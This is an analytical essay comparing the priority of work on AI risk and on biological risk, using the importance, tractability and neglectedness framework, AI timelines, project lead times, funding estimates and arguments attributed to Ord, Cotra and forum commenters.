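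Neglectedness is one divided by the resources already in the field, so a field with a tenth of the money is ten times as neglected. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. The framework scores every factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying.

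The formula works best when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. This is usually the case, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. But a stock of masks too small to keep hospitals and power stations running, for example, might achieve little until somebody doubles it.

### Where time enters

Importance depends on the time horizon. Based on the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for a catastrophe, engineered pathogens can be a more important cause than AI through 2030, even though AI is more important through 2100.

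Tractability depends on whether researchers finish the work in time. Even a very good method for aligning AI systems solves none of the problem if they complete it a year after a misaligned system takes control.

Neglectedness depends on the people and money still to come, as well as those already there. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to allow for future effort, beyond considering where resources are heading. The size of the effect is easy to illustrate. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers and grows steadily to 10,000 over ten years. If the danger comes in ten years, the field will have put in about 39,000 years of work by then. If it comes in two, the total is only about 2,500. One extra year of work is therefore about 15 times as large a share of the total on the shorter timeline. (This treats early and late work as equally useful, which they rarely are.)

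A short AI timeline therefore makes AI more important in the near term and work on it more neglected. It also rules out projects that take too long, and for some people that outweighs the other two effects.

A smaller risk can deserve attention first if it is more urgent and the larger one can wait. Suppose a team could do two projects, each taking three years. One would prevent a small danger expected in four years, and the other a danger ten times as large expected in twenty. The team can finish both in time only if it starts with the smaller danger. If it has time for only one project, it should choose the larger danger.

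This reasoning is harder to apply to pathogens and AI, though people sometimes do so because pathogens are the danger we already face. Delay affects the two kinds of project differently. A project that would lower the annual risk from pathogens by a tenth loses one year of protection for each year it is late, which is 0.005 percentage points of risk reduction if the annual risk is 0.05%. A project that has to be ready before advanced AI arrives may lose all of its value if it is late. Assuming a constant arrival rate, a year's delay reduces its expected value by 13% if the median wait is five years, and by 3.4% if it is twenty. On a short timeline, AI can be both the larger and the more urgent risk.

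### Ord on when to do the work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) considers how the value of a given amount of work depends on when it is done. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people can see better what would help when a threat is closer. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have been a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

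Several considerations favour starting early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Education and better organisation bring benefits for as long as people use them. Work that attracts more workers or money can compound. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that fast growth might also weaken a movement or change its values. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

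He concluded that for the next decade people should concentrate on growth, training and setting a direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while building up resources in 2014 might have ten times the value of doing so later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or earns the subject enough academic respect to attract others.

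That advice relied on a survey of AI experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord expected to have 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, and twelve of those years have passed. On the short timeline described earlier, the period for building up has ended, and by Ord's reasoning people should do direct work on AI now. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who accepts that date has 24 years left, close to the low end of Ord's range, and could still follow most of his advice.

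Biology doesn't have a single deadline of this kind. Nearsightedness is a serious problem for work on a vaccine against one pathogen that an attacker might design in 2045, but it matters much less for masks and air filters, which work against almost any airborne pathogen. Ord made a similar point about money and political influence, which people can redirect once they know more.

### Lead times

The lead time of a project is the period between starting it and getting the benefit. If advanced AI has the same chance of arriving every year and a median wait of *M* years, the chance that a project with a lead time of *L* years finishes first is

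2^(−L/M)

If the median wait for advanced AI is five years, a ten-year project has a 25% chance of finishing before it arrives. If the median wait is twenty years, a thirty-year project has a 35% chance, so a technology that takes that long to develop loses about two-thirds of its expected value if advanced AI makes it useless.

Ord returned to the subject in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The formula gives a similar figure, 75%, for a median wait of twelve years.

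For longer projects the formula can be much too pessimistic, because many forecasters who expect AI soon also think it might take decades. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median in early 2026 was 2030 but who gave a 10% chance that AI matching top human experts was more than 25 years away. A constant arrival rate with the same median would put that chance below 3%. Someone with Kokotajlo's beliefs should still keep some slow projects, particularly those with very large payoffs.

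The table applies the formula to four kinds of work that people often recommend, with alignment research split in two. The lead times are rough assumptions, and different ones would change the percentages.

| Work | Assumed lead time | Finishes first: 2-year median | 5-year median | 20-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on existing models | 1 year | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | 2 years | 50% | 76% | 93% |
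| Passing and enforcing an AI law | 3 years | 35% | 66% | 90% |
| Building a pathogen detection network | 5 years | 18% | 50% | 84% |
| A new theoretical approach to alignment | 10 years | 3% | 25% | 71% |

The two kinds of alignment research are further apart than any other pair in the table. AI policy work varies as much, because it includes both helping to draft a bill this year and studying to become a senior official in fifteen years. A change of timeline may therefore be a stronger reason to change projects within a field than to change fields.

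Some projects also bring benefits before they are finished. Half a stockpile protects half as many people, and a detection network can start in a few airports, but an unfinished theory may be useless and a bill has no effect until it passes. When these early benefits are counted, protective equipment compares better with other projects than its lead time suggests.

Finishing before advanced AI arrives matters less for biological work, because an attack could come before then and some of the danger might continue afterwards. A stockpile finished two years after AI arrives could still save lives. But if AI ends the danger from pathogens, a short timeline reduces the value of biological work, because the work is less likely to be finished in time and, if it is, there are fewer years left for it to protect people.

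AI policy also has to cope with the possibility that the situation it was designed for will change. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading, a different president will be in office and the technology may have changed. Rules written for today's leading companies could by then apply to the wrong ones. He recommends hedging against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies. He thinks governments do too little of this, but people who already work on AI risk may do too much and so neglect projects that take five years or more.

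He adds that work on AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than whether a project finishes in time. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

### Cotra's advice to generalists

The clearest recommendation to work on the smaller risk comes from *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, October 2025). Ajeya Cotra put existential risk at about 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology. But she thought a number of generalists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. By generalists she meant people good at operations, research, writing and generally getting things done.

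Her lowest figure for AI is about 7 times her highest for biology, and her highest for AI is 30 times her lowest for biology. For an extra person to do more good in biology, the field must therefore be 7 to 30 times as good as AI on tractability and neglectedness combined. That is a lead of about two to three points on 80,000 Hours' scale, which is large but not unusual, since a field with a tenth of another's funding scores two points higher on neglectedness alone.

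Cotra argued that biological risk is much more neglected than AI risk and has plenty of straightforward practical work that could remove a large part of the problem. Her examples were detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. She thought such work was hard to find in AI outside technical safety research. Generalists who work on AI often can't tell whether their work matters, or even whether it does more good than harm, while an engineer testing a respirator quickly finds out whether it works. She especially recommended moving to biological risk to people with a background in physics, engineering or materials science, and said they needed less knowledge of biology than they might assume.

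These priorities depend on who is choosing and when. A machine-learning researcher may be far more useful in AI than in biology, while a mechanical engineer may be far more useful in biology. 80,000 Hours says that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one. Differences that large could offset Cotra's entire factor of 7 to 30. However, that figure compares different people in the same field, and few people would be outstanding in biosecurity but only average in AI.

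Her figures also need some care, because she said that biology was not her field and that she relied largely on her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie for the size of the risk. She also suggested that readers apply to work with his team, which was starting and expanding organisations in the field, so the post was partly a recruitment notice. She guessed that the 1% to 3% includes people who use AI to make worse pathogens, whether they release them on purpose or by accident, and excludes a misaligned AI that uses a pathogen to seize power. The range also assumes short timelines, similar to her own.

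Masks and detection systems might also help against pathogens used by an AI, so the benefits of biosecurity extend beyond the risk counted under biology. Cotra accepted that her ratio therefore favours AI somewhat. She didn't think the effect was large, because an AI has other ways to take control.

Lifland objected that the probability of catastrophe leaves out much of what is at stake with AI. If humanity survives, advanced AI may still determine who holds power and how good the future is, and people might want to work on whatever will have the most influence over that future. In ITN terms, this objection raises the importance of AI above the 7 to 30 times that the risks imply. Cotra replied that anyone moved by those questions and suited to them has a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she thought the comparison with biology was fair for most generalists in AI, who were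 working on takeover and ordinary misuse.

That reply is convincing on its narrow point, since the value of shaping the future shouldn't count in favour of a person whose work doesn't shape it. Thorstad poses a more serious threat to her conclusion. He answered her post by repeating that there is little evidence of any existential risk from biology, and Snyder-Beattie pointed him to mirror life. If the true existential risk from biology were 0.01%, the bottom of the range that 80,000 Hours reports, AI would be 2,000 to 3,000 times as important. It is hard to believe that tractability and neglectedness could make up for that.

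Other people have made the same recommendation for similar reasons. The forum post that urged more work on biological risks from AI claims that biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but lacks people who can run a large project alone. The plan comes from Kevin Esvelt, who proposed delaying dangerous pandemics through controls on access, detecting them early, and defending people with protective equipment and germ-killing light. The poster thought delay had mostly failed and detection had partly succeeded, so most of the remaining work was in defence. Defence also requires manufacturing and logistics more than biology.

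### Staffing and money

An older comment on the same forum compared the number of people working on each risk. It cited a talk in which Todd reported that 18% of engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5. By Toby Ord's figures, AI is only three times as important. The commenter, who worked in biosecurity, concluded that more people should move into that field.

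If the two fields are equally tractable and returns diminish in the usual way, the best split of workers matches the ratio of the fields' importance. An extra person in biosecurity would then do 1.5 times as much good as an extra person in AI. But only about one AI worker in twelve would need to move, because dividing the same 22% three to one gives 16.5% for AI and 5.5% for biosecurity.

Cotra's own estimates point to the opposite conclusion. AI is 7 to 30 times as important as biology and has only 4.5 times as many people working on it, so if the two were equally tractable, an extra person would do 1.5 to 7 times as much good in AI. Her advice could still be right, but only if biology is more tractable by at least that factor, the staffing has changed, or head count is a poor measure of neglectedness.

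It is probably a poor measure, since most people who work on epidemics have nothing to do with effective altruism. An estimate made in early 2024, under contract for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), puts worldwide spending on biosecurity at roughly $130 billion a year. Governments supply up to $100 billion of that, including $24.3 billion from the United States in 2023, and charitable foundations supply about $1 billion. Most of the charitable money pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness. Only around 4% of the charitable money, or $40 million, goes to the priorities of people worried about existential risk, such as better protective equipment and germ-killing light.

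The author spent no more than 40 hours on these figures and expected them to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, or nearer five allowing for uncertainty about what counts as biosecurity. Even a fivefold error would matter much less than the choice of which total to use, since a field that receives $40 million is more than 3,000 times as neglected as one that receives $130 billion.

This is an example of a mistake described in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations. People sometimes define a problem broadly when they estimate its importance and narrowly when they count the money already spent on it, which makes an extra dollar look far more valuable than it is. Someone who takes the whole 1% to 3% as the importance of biology can't use $40 million as the spending on it, because some of the other $130 billion also lowers that risk. One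 reader of the estimate made this point about vaccine research and public health systems in poorer countries. The author replied that such work would help less against a pathogen designed to spread and kill unusually well. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that stronger health systems would remove only 1% of the existential risk supports that reply.

When 80,000 Hours scores how neglected a problem is, it counts only the money that people spend on it deliberately. If other spending already solves much of the problem, doubling the deliberate spending solves less. The method works only if whoever scores tractability lowers the score to account for this.

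Counting the resources for AI safety is no easier. AI companies pay for much research that makes their models follow instructions, because customers want models that do. Some of that research may also make a catastrophe less likely, so it is unclear how much of the spending to count as AI safety.

Future resources could change the answer for both fields. By the same estimate, funders associated with effective altruism provide more than 80% of the charitable money for the most extreme biological risks, so a decision by one or two grantmakers could make the field much less neglected. Governments might also make it less neglected. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people who lead or influence work on existential risk, one respondent wanted their community to put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were the most likely to deal with it soon.

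The survey also shows timelines affecting people's choices. Overall, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The survey is a weak guide to wider opinion because the organisers chose whom to invite and, as one critic complained, circulated essays that favoured some answers.

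### The argument that almost everyone should work on AI

In another forum debate, the original post argued that about 95% of longtermists, people who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the distant future, should work on AI. Its author expected AGI before 2030 and thought that a pathogen able to kill more than 90% of humanity would most likely appear in the second half of the century, if at all. The author therefore considered AI a much larger existential risk in the period that mattered. Because AI safety and governance need a very wide range of skills, the author thought that even most longtermists trained in biology should switch to AI.

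A critic replied that this accounts only for importance. If AI were 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe but 10,000 times less tractable, people would do more good working on biology. The critic also thought that such a strong conclusion required near certainty about every step, including whether civilisation would recover from a collapse that left hundreds of millions of people alive.

Another forum user replied that tractability rarely differs so much between problems, and had argued elsewhere that even a hundredfold difference is unusual. The post's author added that biology was not obviously the easier problem, since some people believed that effective altruists had made biological risk worse by spreading dangerous ideas. The author conceded that better arguments about permanent collapse would be the most likely to change the conclusion.

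The reply about importance is logically correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the gap. If tractability seldom differs by more than a factor of 100, differences in tractability could easily outweigh Cotra's ratio of 7 to 30 but would rarely outweigh a ratio of 2,000. The factor of 100 is only a rule of thumb. 80,000 Hours' scoring scale allows for a factor of up to 10,000, from problems that doubling the effort would solve completely to problems where it would solve 0.01%. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* also urges care in assuming that tractability doesn't vary much. The rule is least reliable for problems that may be impossible to solve in the time available, and some people think alignment on a short timeline is one of them.

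Another commenter argued that a person very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce total existential risk more by continuing that work than by doing mediocre work on AI. The argument applies equally to pathogens. Humanity also has to survive until AGI arrives to benefit from safe AGI, but this matters less if AGI is only a few years away, because the annual risks of other disasters add up to little in that time.

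### How tournament participants would have divided resources

The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants about priorities as well as probabilities, at the start and again at the end. Hadshar describes three questions. Participants divided an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk among several causes, and then the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields. Finally, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on avoiding catastrophes.

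Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the final survey the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups gave AI a smaller share on that question than on the other two.

Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded. The first two questions are about where a little more money would help, so the answers depend on how neglected each risk is. The third removes that factor by assuming no existing spending. The perception that AI was underfunded would explain how superforecasters who thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity could still give the next $10,000 to AI.

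Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. The $10,000 question mentioned existential risk and the $50 billion question catastrophic risk. The same superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, so they may have been answering about different events. Either way, people who disagreed greatly about the size of the AI risk agreed that the next dollar should go to reducing it, and they did so before AI progress overtook most of their forecasts. But their view that work on AI risk was underfunded in 2022 is not evidence that it still is.

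### Two worked comparisons

A timeline can change which of two projects is better, even if the projects stay the same. Suppose an AI project and a biological project cost the same and each take two years. The AI project would cut the conditional risk of catastrophe by 0.1% of its value, and the biological project would cut the annual risk from pathogens by 1% of its value, which gives biology a tenfold advantage in tractability and neglectedness combined. Suppose also that the conditional risk from AI is 10% and the annual risk from pathogens is 0.05%, where both are risks of a disaster that kills more than 1% of humanity.

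The AI project helps if it finishes before advanced AI arrives, so its benefit is

0.1% × 10% × 2^(−2/M)

In the first comparison, the arrival of advanced AI ends the danger from pathogens. The biological project then protects people only between its completion and that date. Allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, its benefit is

1% × 0.05% × (M / ln 2) × 2^(−2/M)

The table gives the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, in cases per 100,000. It does not account for the small chance that both catastrophes would have happened.

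| Median wait for advanced AI | AI project | Biological project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.6 | 2.7 | AI, 2.8 times |
| 20 years | 9.3 | 13.5 | Biology, 1.4 times |

The ranking reverses when the median wait passes about 14 years. Most of the change comes from the biological project, which has four times as many years to be useful on the long timeline if it finishes first. The AI project is only slightly more likely to be ready in time. In this example, a person who moves from the long timeline to the short one should therefore change projects, even if their views on how dangerous AI is and how good each project is stay the same.

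The second comparison differs only in assuming that advanced AI does not change the annual risk from pathogens, which continues for 50 years from today. The biological project protects people for the last 48 of those years, no matter when advanced AI arrives.

| Median wait for advanced AI | AI project | Biological project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.6 | 24 | Biology, 3.2 times |
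| 20 years | 9.3 | 24 | Biology, 2.6 times |

In this case, the biological project stays ahead on both timelines as long as today's risk from pathogens lasts at least 21 years. Assuming 50 years of constant risk is generous to biology, but the result doesn't depend on it.
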